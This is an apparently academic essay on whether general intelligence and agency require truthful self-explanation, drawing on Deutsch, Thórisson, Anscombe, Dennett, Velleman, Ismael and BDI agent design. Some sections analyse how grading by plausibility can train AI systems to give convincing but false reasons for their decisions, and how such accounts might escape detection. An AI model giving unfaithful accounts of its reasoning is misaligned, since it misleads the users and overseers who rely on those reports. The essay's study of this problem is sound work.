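In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), the physicist David Deutsch reserves the word "thinking" for processes that can create explanatory knowledge, and holds that an AGI would have to do this. His argument starts with imitation, such as early humans learning to make fire by watching each other. Someone who sees another person cut a groove in wood and pack it with kindling has to guess what each action is for to know which parts to copy. Most guesses are wrong at first, so the learner also needs a way to correct them.

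Shifting probability between existing guesses is not enough, because somebody has to think of the right guess first. Deutsch therefore follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows by conjecture and criticism. He concludes that any thinking being, biological or artificial, must create knowledge this way.

Deutsch therefore thinks that nobody can specify an AGI by its outputs. Programmers have improved chess programs by narrowing their search to moves that are likely to win. An AGI could also learn to win at chess, but it could decide halfway through to play the most interesting move or invent a different game. The whole space of ideas must be open to it. For this reason, Deutsch rejects the usual engineering method of setting a testable objective and training a program to meet it.

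Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, turns a similar view into formal definitions. Explanatory knowledge has to meet three conditions:

- it comes from a cycle of conjecture, criticism and error correction
- it supports reasoning about what would happen if something were different
- it accounts for observations by proposing mechanisms that nobody has observed

Intelligence is then how efficiently a system creates explanatory knowledge, and competence is its ability to use that knowledge. An AGI is a non-biological system that can create and improve explanatory knowledge, limited only by the laws of physics. Under these definitions, a program that had absorbed every physics textbook could be very competent but have little intelligence.

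Thomas puts current language models in roughly that position because training only selects among a fixed family of functions, without enlarging it. This is open to doubt, because a model with fixed weights can still write down a hypothesis, test it and replace it. The best systems now do more or less this when they work out the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games. The theories they express in text change even though the family of functions does not. Whether or not Thomas is right about today's models, the definition clearly requires a general intelligence to be able to explain things.

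### Thórisson's explanation hypothesis

Thórisson (2021) reaches the same conclusion by starting from learning. In *The ‘Explanation Hypothesis’ in General Self-Supervised Learning*, he claims that a system must generate explanations to learn about all sorts of unfamiliar things without a teacher.

1. A general learner may begin with almost no knowledge of a new phenomenon, and must build that knowledge through its own actions and measurements.
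2. The phenomenon may be of a kind that the designers never foresaw, so they can't have supplied the right categories in advance.
3. Much of what the learner comes up with will be wrong, so it must treat its ideas as hypotheses and be able to revise them.
4. To form sensible hypotheses, it has to pick out whatever it already knows that is relevant. Nobody can work this out beforehand, so the learner must do it on the spot, on the basis of evidence. This is abduction, or reasoning from an observation to what might best explain it.
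5. Some hypotheses will conflict, and learning succeeds only if the conflicts diminish over time.
6. To reduce the conflicts, the learner must weigh arguments for and against each hypothesis. A coherent set of such arguments is an explanation.
7. Explanation is therefore necessary both for forming hypotheses and for choosing between them, and general self-supervised learning depends on it.

Thórisson judges hypotheses by their usefulness, because a learner in a complicated world can never be certain that they are true. For example, someone who believes flamingos are pink because of the carotene in their food can change the birds' diet and see whether their colour changes.

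The sixth step is the weakest, because a learner might conceivably improve its knowledge without using arguments. Thórisson replies that any process that ranks the options by the evidence is functionally equivalent to reasoning, however the machine carries it out. This reply protects the hypothesis but makes it less informative, because if ranking rival guesses by the evidence counts as explaining, then a learner with rival guesses explains almost by definition.

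He does add a more substantial requirement, that knowledge must come in separate pieces the learner can inspect and revise one by one. In 2021 he thought neural networks did not meet it, because they learned everything in one long training session and then stopped. A network that kept learning from experience for years without such pieces would be evidence against his view.

### From explaining the world to explaining oneself

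A system may be able to explain the colour of flamingos but not why it chose to study them. Thórisson acknowledges this gap and says that explaining one's thoughts and actions to others is not his topic. He accepts that a rabbit relies on internal explanations as it learns its way through a forest, but notes that "rabbits are not known for explaining anything". The rest of the rabbit's mind need not have access to the processes that produce these explanations.

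He comes closest to requiring self-explanation when he argues that a general learner must be capable of reflection. It has to keep track of how and why it acquired its knowledge, so that it can tell good ways of learning from bad ones. Such a system could report why it believes something, but it could still be unable to explain its preferences. For example, a self-driving taxi could report why it believes the motorway is closed but not why it prefers the river road when both roads are open, because it may not be able to inspect the learned rule that picks the route.

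In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, Deutsch writes that AGIs will be capable of self-awareness because they will be capable of awareness of every deep and subtle thing, including themselves. He is unimpressed by merely behavioural self-awareness, such as using a mirror to find out facts about oneself, which he thinks any competent programmer could give a computer. A forum essay, *Sapience, understanding, and “AGI”*, similarly argues that the skill of testing and improving one's understanding works on almost any subject, so it should also work on one's own thinking.

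This is a good argument that a general intelligence could investigate itself, but it doesn't follow that the system would have true answers ready when asked. Similarly, most people could learn organic chemistry, but few know any. On Popper's account, first guesses are usually wrong, and there is no obvious reason to exempt guesses about oneself. A general explainer might have to run experiments on its own behaviour to discover why it acts as it does, and it would qualify as an AGI before it had run any.

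Thomas goes slightly further, requiring that an AGI be able to create, change and delete its own policies and objectives. A system probably couldn't do that well without knowing something about how its policies work, but it could do it without telling anyone. Deutsch insists that an AGI must be free to disobey. It could refuse to play chess or to show that it can, so presumably it could also lie about its actions or refuse to explain them.

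In 2025 Deutsch accepted a test in which a system gives an account of itself. At a public conversation on 24 September, Sam Altman asked him to suppose that a future GPT-8 worked out quantum gravity, the missing theory that would reconcile gravity with quantum physics, and "could tell you its story of how it did it", including why it had decided to work on that problem (SlashGear, *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*). Windows Central reports that Deutsch agreed this would be convincing. His reason, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, is that human thinking is primarily about choosing motivations, and that we know people are general intelligences from their stories.

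This test comes closer to requiring self-explanation than any other proposal discussed here. Physicists could check the theory against calculations and observations, but they would have much more trouble checking the story. A GPT-8 that had found the theory by trying millions of equations could still produce a moving story of curiosity and insight. Altman did not say that the story had to be true. On Deutsch's reasoning it would need to be, because an invented story about choosing a problem is no evidence that the system chose it.

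### What Google DeepMind means by metacognition

The early definition that included "a reasonable degree of self-understanding" doesn't specify what to test. Google DeepMind's 2026 framework, by Burnell and colleagues, is far more specific and divides metacognition, meaning knowledge and control of one's own thinking, into ten abilities.

| Ability | What the system must be able to do |
|---|---|
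| Knowledge of limitations | Know what it can and can't do |
| Knowledge of learning processes | Know how it learns, and what helps or hinders it |
| Metamemory | Know what is in its memory and how it stores and retrieves it |
| Knowledge of behavioural patterns | Know its own habits and tendencies |
| Confidence calibration | Estimate how likely an answer is to be right or an action to succeed |
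| Judgments of learning | Keep track of its progress with new material |
| Error monitoring | Notice its own mistakes |
| Source judgments | Tell where a piece of information came from |
| Error correction | Change its approach in order to put mistakes right |
| Learning strategy selection | Choose how to study, for instance by leaving material it already knows |

The list does not include giving true reasons for one's actions. A taxi that says it nearly always takes the river road shows knowledge of its behavioural patterns, but it may not know what causes them. Source judgments seem closer to explanations, but they concern information rather than decisions. The taxi might correctly remember that a passenger told it about a road closure, even if the closure had no influence on its route. It could also be perfectly calibrated, arriving on time on 70% of the trips for which it gives a 70%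 chance, without being able to explain why it took any particular turn.

Elsewhere in the framework, under social cognition, Burnell and colleagues include the ability to reason about other people's beliefs and intentions, which they consider important for explaining what others do. They list no matching ability to explain one's own behaviour. Social cognition also includes deception, the ability to mislead others by hiding or disguising one's intentions, with a note that this could be harmful in some contexts. In principle, a system could therefore raise its score by giving a convincing false account of why it did something.

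These gaps follow from Burnell and colleagues' decision to measure what a system can accomplish rather than how it does so, which lets them compare machines of any design. An explanation is faithful only if it correctly describes how the system reached its decision, and an examiner can't check that from results alone. They also treat a system's tendencies as separate from its abilities, and honesty is at least partly a tendency. They think tendencies need testing before anyone puts a system to use, and they concede that good tests of metacognition are still lacking. Someone could add a test of faithful self-explanation later, but the present definition doesn't require one.

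### Why graders reward plausible answers

Other definitions depend only on performance. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote in 1976 that they measured a system's intelligence by its ability to achieve stated ends despite difficulties. *Stream-of-consciousness thoughts on language and AI* quotes this passage as typical of the field. Legg and Hutter's formula, which adds up rewards, belongs to the same tradition, as does the "modern Turing test" of DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, described in Fortune (2023). In that test, an AI must turn $100,000 into $1 million by thinking up a product, finding manufacturers and selling the product online. A system could pass without ever giving a reason for its decisions.

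Under definitions of this kind, a system has to explain itself only if some task rewards it for doing so, and many tasks would. OpenAI's charter refers to most economically valuable work, and much of that work involves giving reasons. Doctors tell patients why they recommend an operation, and banks tell applicants why they turned down a loan. A machine that took over these jobs would have to produce explanations that patients, customers and employers accept.

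Whether the explanations would also have to be true depends on what the grader can see. Suppose a bank's program rejects an application because of the applicant's postcode. One version of the program says so. Another version says that the applicant's income is low in relation to their debts, which is true but played no part in the decision. The grader sees the application, the decision and the explanation, and gives a score:

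score = f(application, decision, explanation)

The brackets do not include the cause of the decision, so two programs that make the same decision and give the same explanation must get the same score, even if the explanation is true of only one of them. Worse, most graders would probably prefer the remark about income because it sounds like sensible banking, so the unfaithful explanation would score higher. Training the program to improve its score would then train it to talk about income.

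The argument doesn't show that capable systems will usually give false reasons, since the true reason is often the most convincing one available. It also doesn't apply when the grader can change the supposed cause and check the result. For example, an examiner could ask the program what would have changed its decision, and then resubmit the application with a different postcode. A performance definition could include such tasks, and a system would then need some ability to explain itself truthfully to count as an AGI. But neither DeepMind's ten faculties nor the ten abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition include such a task.

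### Would long cooperation expose false accounts?

A defender of performance definitions could reply that a general agent, unlike an exam-taker, has to work with people for months or years, and that false reasons would give those people false expectations. If a taxi said it took the river road to avoid traffic lights, a regular passenger would stop believing it once new lights went up there and the taxi kept using the road. If people abandon partners whose stated reasons don't help predict their behaviour, then success at long cooperation might require faithful explanations even though the definition doesn't mention them.

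There is something to this, because a long partnership offers many chances to catch a false account. Suppose the taxi's stated reason and its real one point to different routes on one trip in 50. Over 100 trips, the chance that this happens at least once is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

But the passenger also has to notice. If they spot only one in ten of these cases, the chance of catching the taxi out falls to

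1 − 0.998^100 ≈ 18%

And if 100 different passengers take one trip each, none of them will see a pattern unless the taxi company compares their trips.

A harder problem arises when the stated reason and the real one always lead to the same action. Thomas restates the standard result that observation alone can't, in general, establish what causes what. When two things always occur together, either may cause the other, or some third thing may cause both. As long as the roads with few traffic lights are also the roads that were common in the taxi's training, its choices will fit both explanations equally well, even over years of riding in it. To tell the explanations apart, somebody has to change one factor while leaving the other alone. Colleagues sometimes test each other this way, so working together is more informative than just watching, but people seldom run such tests unless they are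 already suspicious.

The taxi can also change its story. Once the new lights are in place, it might say that it likes the river road for its smooth surface. Each new explanation has to fit only the trips so far, and a passenger would have to remember or write down the earlier ones to notice that the reasons keep changing. Long cooperation therefore discourages some false accounts, especially those that lead people to expect the wrong thing in situations they care about, but a test of performance still does not require the system to tell the truth.

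The taxi could also satisfy its passenger without ever giving a true account of its first trip. Suppose it said that it chose the river road because the road had no traffic lights. If lights were later installed, it could start avoiding the road to be consistent with what it had said. The passenger's expectations would then be correct, although the original explanation was false. According to narrative theories of agency, people do something similar when they act in keeping with the stories they tell about themselves.

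## Is telling one's own story part of being an agent?

When the taxi changes its route to match what it has said, its statement becomes one of the causes of its behaviour. Some philosophers think this kind of influence can turn a mere mechanism into an agent. On their view, self-narration (a running account in words of what one is doing and why) is part of how an agent decides what to do, as well as a commentary on what it does. The argument starts from an older question about what makes an action intentional.

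### Anscombe's question "Why?"

In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Anscombe held that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls this approach strikingly social because it defines an action by a question that somebody could ask about it.

A person filling a kettle can answer the question "Why are you doing that?" with "to make tea". Someone whose leg jerks as they fall asleep has no reason to offer, so the question doesn't apply. It also doesn't apply if the person can truthfully reply "I didn't know I was doing that". For example, a woman taking a short cut across a lawn may not know that she is treading on seedlings. She is taking the short cut intentionally but not treading on the seedlings intentionally, although both descriptions are of the same walk. But "for no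 particular reason" is an acceptable answer, and a person who says it about a doodle was still doodling intentionally.

Anscombe adds that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves. A man may have to hear his stomach rumble to know that it is rumbling, but he doesn't have to watch his hands to know that he is making a sandwich. *Interpreting Anscombe's Intention §32ff* (Newstead, 2009) reports that this claim has met with scepticism and charges of confusion. The scepticism is understandable, because a man whose pen has run dry may think he is writing a letter, and he would have to look at the page to discover his mistake.

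Anscombe's example of a shopping list illustrates the claim. A man buys things from a list while a detective follows him and writes down whatever he puts in his basket. Thompson (1998) explains in *Intention*, an encyclopedia article on Anscombe's book, that to correct a mismatch between list and basket, the detective changes the list, while the shopper changes what is in the basket. A person who says "I'm making tea" while reaching for the coffee is in the shopper's position, and should put the coffee back.

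A statement about one's own action can therefore guide the action instead of describing something already settled. But Anscombe does not require agents to narrate what they do. The question "Why?" must apply to the action, even if nobody asks it. She discusses a man who moves his arm to work a pump, works the pump to fill a house's water tank, and fills the tank to poison the people inside. Each description answers "Why?" about the one before. The series shows how the descriptions of his action are related, and she thinks it would be absurd to suppose that he recites it to himself.

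Anscombe also doubts that agents have the final say about their own intentions. In another version of the story, the man knows the water is poisonous but says he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. She asks whether people can determine their intentions just by saying what they are.

### Dennett's novel-writing machine

In *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett compares the self to a centre of gravity. A chair's centre of gravity is a useful fiction. It helps people predict whether the chair will topple, though it is not one of the chair's atoms. Dennett argues that selves are also useful fictions, which help people predict and make sense of one another.

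One objection is that fictional characters have real authors. Ishmael, who narrates *Moby-Dick*, would not exist without Herman Melville. Dennett answers with a thought experiment about a computer that writes novels. Its designers give it general information and partly random ways of starting a plot, but no particular story. It prints "Call me Gilbert" and continues with Gilbert's life. Dennett stipulates that the machine is not conscious and doesn't think, so Gilbert's author is not a self.

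Dennett next puts the computer on wheels and gives it a television camera. Gilbert's adventures now match the robot's. If you hit the robot with a baseball bat, the story soon has someone who looks like you hitting Gilbert with one. When the robot gets locked in a closet, it calls "Help me!", and it sends whoever lets it out a note signed "Love, Gilbert". The story helps people follow what the robot is doing, but Dennett maintains that the computer still doesn't know what it is doing, or even that it is creating a character, and he says the same of the human brain.

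Dennett concludes that people are all novelists. They try to fit behaviour that comes from many partly independent brain systems into one good story, often with little attention to the truth. The story can also grow when someone asks about it. John Updike wrote several novels about a former basketball player called Rabbit Angstrom. If readers had asked what Rabbit was like as a teenager, Updike could have written another novel that settled matters the earlier books had left open. Dennett thinks people extend their own stories in much the same way when others question them. If so, a person who answers "Why did you do that?" may be inventing a reason while appearing to remember one.

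### Velleman's reply

The philosopher J. David Velleman accepts that people invent the characters they play, but thinks they really are those characters. In *Self to Self*, Velleman (2020) points out that a robot clever enough to send a thank-you note would also be clever enough to say "I'm going into the closet. Don't lock the door" before going in. Keeping its word would be useful, because if it went somewhere else and got stuck, people would look for it in the closet.

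People do this too. Someone pottering around the office at the end of the day says "I'm going home" because saying so will get them moving. Velleman argues from such cases that a self-narrating robot could be an agent:

1. Gilbert keeps its story and its behaviour in agreement in both directions. It says what it has done, and it also does what it has said.
2. What Gilbert says is therefore one of the causes of what it does.
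3. When its other motives are closely balanced, there are several things Gilbert could say about its next action, any of which would come true if it said it.
4. The part of Gilbert that writes the story has to pick one of them. By picking what to say, it decides what Gilbert will do.
5. It picks whatever makes the most sense as a continuation of the story, given Gilbert's circumstances and internal states. Those circumstances and states are then its reasons.
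6. A system in which one part settles what to do on the basis of reasons is a unified agent.

The third step is easier to follow with numbers. In Velleman's example, one routine sends Gilbert to the closet for new batteries while another sends it to the library to fetch a book for a professor. Suppose the pulls towards the closet and the library have strengths of 6 and 5, and that announcing a destination adds 2 to its pull. If Gilbert says "closet", the closet wins by 8 to 5. If it says "library", the library wins by 7 to 6. Both statements would come true. In general, if the pulls are c and l and an announcement adds s, Gilbert's word can settle the matter only when

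|c − l| < s

If the batteries are nearly flat, c might be 9. Gilbert would then go to the closet even after saying "I'm on my way to the library". Velleman regards the human equivalent as weakness of will, as when someone says they are leaving and then stays.

The fifth step could easily become circular. If an action makes sense only because there is a reason for it, then making sense can't be what explains reasons. Velleman avoids this by saying that an action makes sense if it has a satisfying causal explanation. Suppose Gilbert is locked in and has just said it is getting frightened. "I'm breaking down the door" follows well, because fear causes attempts to escape, whereas "I think I'll back up my hard disk" does not. People similarly look for an action that their own beliefs and desires would explain.

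Velleman concludes that the robot Gilbert's story is true even though Gilbert makes it up. The character in the story acts partly because of what he says about himself, and so does Gilbert.

Some evidence suggests that people work this way. Velleman cites research in which far more people predicted that they would vote than average turnout would suggest, and those who predicted it then voted at an above-average rate. This comparison is weak on its own, since keen voters are also more likely to predict that they will vote. Other experiments are more convincing because the researchers changed what people believed about themselves. In one, they artificially aroused their subjects and led some to interpret the feeling as annoyance and others as euphoria, and the subjects tended to act accordingly. In another, shy people behaved less shyly among strangers after researchers led them to blame their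 anxiety on something else.

Velleman admits his reasons for believing in a drive to make sense of oneself are philosophical rather than empirical. He thinks his argument would still show how an agent is possible even if humans turned out to work differently.

### Ismael's ship

Velleman and Dennett could watch the same robot and read its story about itself, yet disagree about whether the story has any effect. *Saving the Baby* (Ismael, 2006), a philosophical paper on Dennett's theory, distinguishes three designs that are hard to tell apart from the outside.

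| Design | Does it combine its information into one picture of itself and its surroundings? | Does that picture guide its actions? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-organising system | No | There is no such picture |
| System that steers by a map containing itself | Yes | Yes |
| Dennett's self-narrator, as Ismael reads him | Yes | No |

A termite colony is a self-organising system. It builds elaborate mounds and sends out raiding parties, but no termite has a plan for either. Each termite responds to what is around it, and the mounds and raids result from their combined behaviour.

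Ismael's example of the second design is a ship. The crew take readings from their instruments, and a computer uses them to place a small model of the ship on a map. The computer compares the ship's position with its destination and chooses a course, such as due north. The crew carry out the order, take new readings, and the cycle repeats. They could be automatons with no idea where the ship is. The ship's position appears only on the map, which guides the ship.

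In the third design, the system goes through the same stages and produces reasons and orders, but the orders have no effect because other mechanisms already control its behavior.

To tell the second design from the third, someone would have to interfere with the map. If an engineer moves the model ship ten miles east on the screen, a ship that steers by the map will change course. A ship of Dennett's kind will log the wrong position and carry on as before. Reading the logs might never reveal the difference, because both could contain the sentence "we turned north to reach the port" and both ships could turn north. Whether a narration affects behaviour matters so much to Velleman's argument because a narrator that has no effect on behaviour can't be what decides.

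Ismael finds Dennett's design improbable in living things because they rarely evolve equipment that uses a lot of resources and does nothing. This presumption is reasonable but isn't decisive, because a story with no influence on its teller could still be useful by influencing other people.

Dennett sometimes treats narration as affecting what the speaker does, as Ismael acknowledges. In the essay about Gilbert, he speculates about an ancestor who was used to asking others for help and one day asked a question when nobody was there. The ancestor heard the question and came up with an answer, because talking aloud had connected two parts of the brain that had no better way to communicate.

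Ismael's map does not have to be verbal. The screen in the ship's cabin only lets people see what is going on, and the computer could store the same information in any form the rest of the ship could use. Such a ship could cross an ocean expertly without being able to tell a passenger where it was going. Human self-models are partly in language and include a personal past, but steering requires neither. Ismael therefore gives a good argument that a self-model can be the centre of control in an agent, but not that the agent has to put it into words.

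### Animals, infants and people without life stories

A cat stalking a bird and a baby reaching for a spoon both seem to act, though neither tells a story about what it is doing. Anscombe treats "intentional" as a term for a way of describing events, and includes intention in animals in the same discussion. An observer can say that the cat is crouching in order to catch the bird, even though the cat can't say so itself.

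Velleman's defenders can reply that his theory is about a more demanding kind of agency. In *Moving Stories*, Ward (2019) gives the example of someone who intentionally presses the snooze button for the third time but also wants to get up and achieve great things, and would have preferred to act on that desire. A person can take sides between desires in this way, whereas the cat perhaps just acts on the strongest one. Velleman attributes this ability to the drive to act in ways that make sense to oneself. The reply seems fair, but it means that cats and babies are agents in the ordinary sense and that narration matters only to self-government.

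Ward has a different reply, which traces narrative back to infancy. Velleman came to think that stories convey understanding by arousing emotions and then resolving them in a familiar pattern. An infant playing peek-a-boo learns a simple pattern of this kind, anticipating the next stage and reacting if the game goes wrong. As caregivers tell the child stories and the people around it reward behaviour they can understand, the child develops a wish to behave intelligibly. Ward thinks the drive to act reasonably could grow out of this. He also thinks his account improves on Velleman's, which simply adds the drive to a creature that already has competing motives. He says that, as advice for building an agent, Velleman's account is little more helpful than being told to add an immaterial soul.

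Ward gives a plausible account of how children might become self-narrators, but it doesn't show that infants already are. Ward accepts that a baby who has mastered peek-a-boo does not yet understand a narrative, and the baby certainly isn't giving an account of what it is doing.

Some adults say they don't experience their lives as stories either. In *Against Narrativity*, the philosopher Strawson (2004) rejects both the claim that people naturally experience their lives as narratives and the claim that a good life requires it. He describes people he calls Episodic, who have little sense that their present self was there in the distant past or will be there in the distant future. An Episodic woman knows that she went to school but doesn't feel that the self now remembering it was there. Strawson reports that he has no sense of his own life as a narrative.

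Velleman can accept most of this because the stories he has in mind are usually tiny, such as eating a meal, answering a phone or scratching an itch, and people never join them into a single autobiography. Someone with no sense of a life story can still say "I'll get it" when the phone rings and then get up because they said they would.

Ward adds that people may follow narrative patterns without noticing. For example, a doctoral student may persist with a failing thesis because giving up would leave years of work without a satisfying ending. This could be true of Strawson, but if he can be wrong about whether stories shape his decisions, people who say that stories do shape theirs can be wrong too. This defence of self-narration relies on people misunderstanding their own reasoning, so it offers little reassurance that their narration is accurate.

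*Spectator to One's Own Life* also objects that Strawson's case rests on his own report. It argues that the life he describes would probably be psychologically fragmented and would certainly lack integrity. Even if that is right, it is a criticism of how such a person lives, since someone without integrity can still act intentionally.

Velleman has softened his view. According to Ward, he first equated telling a good story about oneself with giving a sound causal explanation of oneself, but later separated the two. For example, the doctoral student's persistence might make a good story even if it is a poor use of time. By 2009 Velleman considered narrative self-understanding partly optional, citing people like Strawson. He still required agents to aim at making causal and psychological sense of themselves, but Ward points out that few people would recognise this as their aim.

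### Why should an agent care about making sense?

The philosopher David Enoch asks why it should matter to anyone if Velleman is right that every agent aims to understand itself. The rules of chess specify how a bishop moves, but they don't give anyone a reason to play chess instead of a game with slightly different rules. Enoch imagines a "shmagent", which *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* describes as lacking whatever is essential to agency but otherwise being as similar to an agent as possible. If you told a shmagent that it wasn't really acting because it didn't aim to understand itself, it could answer that it was happy not to be acting.

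Enoch objects to constitutivism, the view that reasons for action, and perhaps morality, come from the nature of agency. Some constitutivists reply that nobody can ask his question from outside agency, because anyone who asks for a reason is already deliberating as an agent. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that philosophers on both sides have overestimated the objection because they misunderstand where the authority of agency's norms comes from. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* replies that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if there were no reason to be an agent. Similarly, a chess player has a reason to protect the king whether or not anyone has a reason to take up chess.

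Velleman could lose this dispute about the authority of reasons and still be right about what an agent is. However, the shmagent is also a problem for his definition. A shmagent version of Gilbert might fetch batteries, run errands and warn people before it went into the closet, all because its designers had rewarded it for doing so. It would have no interest in making sense of itself. Most engineers would call it an agent. Velleman would say that it doesn't decide for reasons, but someone who didn't already accept his theory of reasons could disagree.

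### True predictions with false reasons

An agent can make its story about itself come true by acting on it, yet still be wrong about why it acted. This is the most serious difficulty in getting agents to explain themselves truthfully.

Suppose the library has a charging point. Gilbert's need for power pulls it towards the library with a strength of 6, and a professor's request for a book adds 1. An instruction to tidy the closet pulls it the other way with a strength of 5. Gilbert says "I'm going to the library to fetch a book for a professor", which adds 2 to the library's pull. The total is now 9 against 5, so Gilbert goes to the library. Its statement is true about the destination and fits its earlier stories about being helpful, and there is a book to fetch.

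But if the professor had cancelled the request and Gilbert had said nothing, it would still have chosen the library, by 6 to 5. If the charging point had been out of order, it would have chosen the closet, by 5 to 3, even after announcing that it was going to fetch the book. Gilbert's choice therefore depended on the charging point, which is missing from the story.

Velleman has an answer, because his narrator has to fit the facts as well as tell a coherent story. He also supposes that Gilbert understands its own inner workings, including which routines are running and where each would send it. A narrator that knew all this and wanted a good causal explanation would mention the charging point. But Gilbert has this knowledge only because Velleman stipulates it. We can't find out whether a real person or machine has such knowledge by thinking about the concept of agency.

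Some of Velleman's own evidence suggests that people often lack accurate self-knowledge. In research he cites, some subjects acted annoyed because they had misidentified the source of an artificially induced feeling. Their account of themselves influenced their behaviour, as he says, but it was wrong about what caused the feeling.

A belief about oneself can even produce evidence that seems to support a false explanation of one's behavior. Velleman discusses a suggestion by the psychologist Prescott Lecky that some intelligent pupils spell badly because they think of themselves as poor spellers and act consistently with that. Velleman thinks Lecky exaggerates, but suppose there is one such pupil. He is right when he says "I'm a poor speller", but wrong if he adds that this is because he has no ability to spell, and each new mistake will make him more confident in that explanation.

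Ismael compares the voice in which a person speaks for themselves with a spokesperson for the US Supreme Court. When the spokesperson announces a ruling, the announcement makes it the court's decision. But an account of how the justices reached the decision describes something that has already happened, so it can be wrong. In a note, Ismael suggests that people may keep records of their own reasoning much as companies explain their actions to shareholders. Accuracy may not be a priority, because the main interest is in whether to endorse the decision and repeat it, so such a record serves more to justify the decision than to explain it.

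### Inner speech and self-prediction in language models

The philosopher Cameron Buckner applies some of these ideas to language models in *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*. He argues that a language model alone makes a poor agent because it lacks things like lasting goals and memories of its own. He suggests using it as the inner speech of a larger system.

His proposal draws on an old disagreement in child psychology. Young children often talk to themselves while they play. Jean Piaget thought this was immature conversation that children outgrow. Lev Vygotsky thought it helped them solve problems and later became silent inner speech. For example, a child learning to tie shoelaces may recite a rhyme about rabbit ears to remember the next step. The rhyme helps because it directs the child's attention and movements, much as Ismael's map directs the ship.

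A language model's running text already has this role in some machines. Buckner describes a robot in which other components add descriptions of the scene and reports of success or failure to the model's input text. When a block proved too heavy to lift, the model generated a suggestion to find a lighter one.

But Buckner does not think that reasoning requires inner speech. Some people report having almost none, and they can plainly reason. They do worse on average at judging rhymes and remembering words, but they don't seem to be significantly worse at switching between tasks. Buckner also describes research in which language models learned to solve certain artificial problems by first producing rows of meaningless dots, which apparently gave the models room for extra computation. A system's words to itself can therefore help it reach an answer without expressing any of the reasoning behind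 it.

Some AI researchers connect language models with agency more directly, by arguing that they are self-predictors. When a model with access to tools predicts that its next words will be a command to search for flights, it writes the command, so the prediction makes itself true. On this view, an action A is something that becomes more likely when the system believes that it will happen:

P(A | the system believes A) > P(A)

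"I will pick up the glass of water" is an action if believing it leads the system to pick up the glass. "The sun will rise" is not, because believing it does not affect the sun. The definition needs some refinement, since "I will no longer be thirsty" would also pass the test, although it is a result of drinking rather than a further action.

This is close to Velleman's account of Gilbert, and it needs the same attention to causes, because an event can be more likely given a belief without the belief causing it. A man who feels a sneeze coming believes he is about to sneeze, and he usually does, but the belief doesn't cause the sneeze. Even a perfect self-predictor, like the taxi that correctly forecast its route, could give a false reason for what it did.

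### What narration contributes to agency

Few of the arguments above support the strong claim that nothing is an agent unless it narrates its own actions. Anscombe requires only that the question "Why?" apply, and Ismael's ship steers without words. Ward observes that even for Velleman, responding to the demands of a coherent story is sufficient for agency but perhaps not necessary. Someone could still reserve the word "agent" for creatures that narrate, but they would then need another word for animals such as cats, which act without narrating.

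Weaker claims about narration, such as that it can help with planning, are much easier to defend. Ward imagines telling himself in the morning that he is now more of a runner than a pub-goer. When he has to choose between a run and the pub that evening, he remembers this and it counts in favour of the run. Ismael makes the more general point that a system with an explicit record of its own past can carry out a long plan in stages. The record doesn't have to be a story, and a list of finished tasks might do.

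Narration also lets an agent commit itself to other people. "Don't lock the door" is useful advice only if Gilbert actually goes into the closet, and a promise to drive a friend to the airport is useless if the driver doesn't turn up. For this purpose, an agent has to be reliable about its future actions. Its account of its reasons matters less, since the friend will catch the plane whether the driver is being kind or wants to try out a new car.

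Finally, narration makes an agent answerable. Ismael notes that when a complex system has a voice that makes public assertions on its behalf, others can treat it as an agent with commitments and entitlements, and can withdraw that status if it breaks its commitments. This is true of companies and governments as well as people. An answerable agent also has to face Anscombe's question, and it matters a great deal whether the reasons it gives are true. The household with the poisoned water would want to know whether the man at the pump was trying to kill them or was just indifferent. But he can be fully answerable for what he did and still lie or be mistaken about his reasons, so an agent's ability to give reasons doesn't guarantee that they are the real ones.

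## How have machines been built that both act and explain?

Whether a machine's stated reasons are its real ones depends largely on how its builders connect the part that decides to the part that explains. Some machines explain an action by looking up the plan that led to it. Others have a second program that takes the machine's actions as input and produces a reason a person might have given. Many recent robots and cars use a single neural network for both words and movements, and one experimental agent learned to act on its own messages.

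### Reading back a plan

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents store the reasons for their decisions in a form people can read. Their beliefs are statements about the world, such as "there is an obstacle ahead". Their desires are long-term goals, and their intentions are the goals they are currently pursuing. A programmer writes plans in advance and specifies when each one applies, and the agent chooses a plan that fits its beliefs.

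*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) gives the example of an agent that fetches coffee. A staff kitchen has free but poor coffee, which the agent can get with its own staff card or a colleague's. Ann, a colleague, has better coffee in her office, but the agent can get it only when she is there. A shop sells good coffee, but the agent needs money to buy it. The program stores all this as a tree, with "get coffee" at the top, the three sources below it and the steps for each source below that.

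Suppose Ann is out, the agent has money, and both cards are available. The agent picks up its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. If someone asks why it picked up its own card, the explainer finds that action in the tree and works upwards. It collects the goal that the action served, the conditions that allowed the action or ruled out alternatives, and the preferences that decided between the remaining options. The answer has six parts:

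- the agent wanted coffee from the kitchen
- it had its own card
- a staff card was available
- Ann was not in her office
- it preferred using its own card to using a colleague's
- it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee

Most people would find the full explanation too long. They usually want to know why the agent did one thing instead of another, so Winikoff lets them ask why it took its own card instead of a colleague's. The explainer then leaves out everything that would explain either choice equally well, such as Ann's absence, and answers only that the agent had its own card and preferred to use it. In a test on 1,000 randomly generated trees, these shorter answers stayed roughly the same length even as the full explanations grew beyond ten parts.

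The explainer reads the same tree that the agent acted on, so it doesn't have to guess the agent's goals or beliefs. Its statements about preferences are less reliable because, in the basic version of the method, it infers them from the choice itself. If the agent could have bought coffee from the shop but went to the kitchen, the explainer reports that it preferred the kitchen, even if the agent picked at random. To avoid this, a builder could store a value for each option and make the agent choose by those values, which the explainer could then read.

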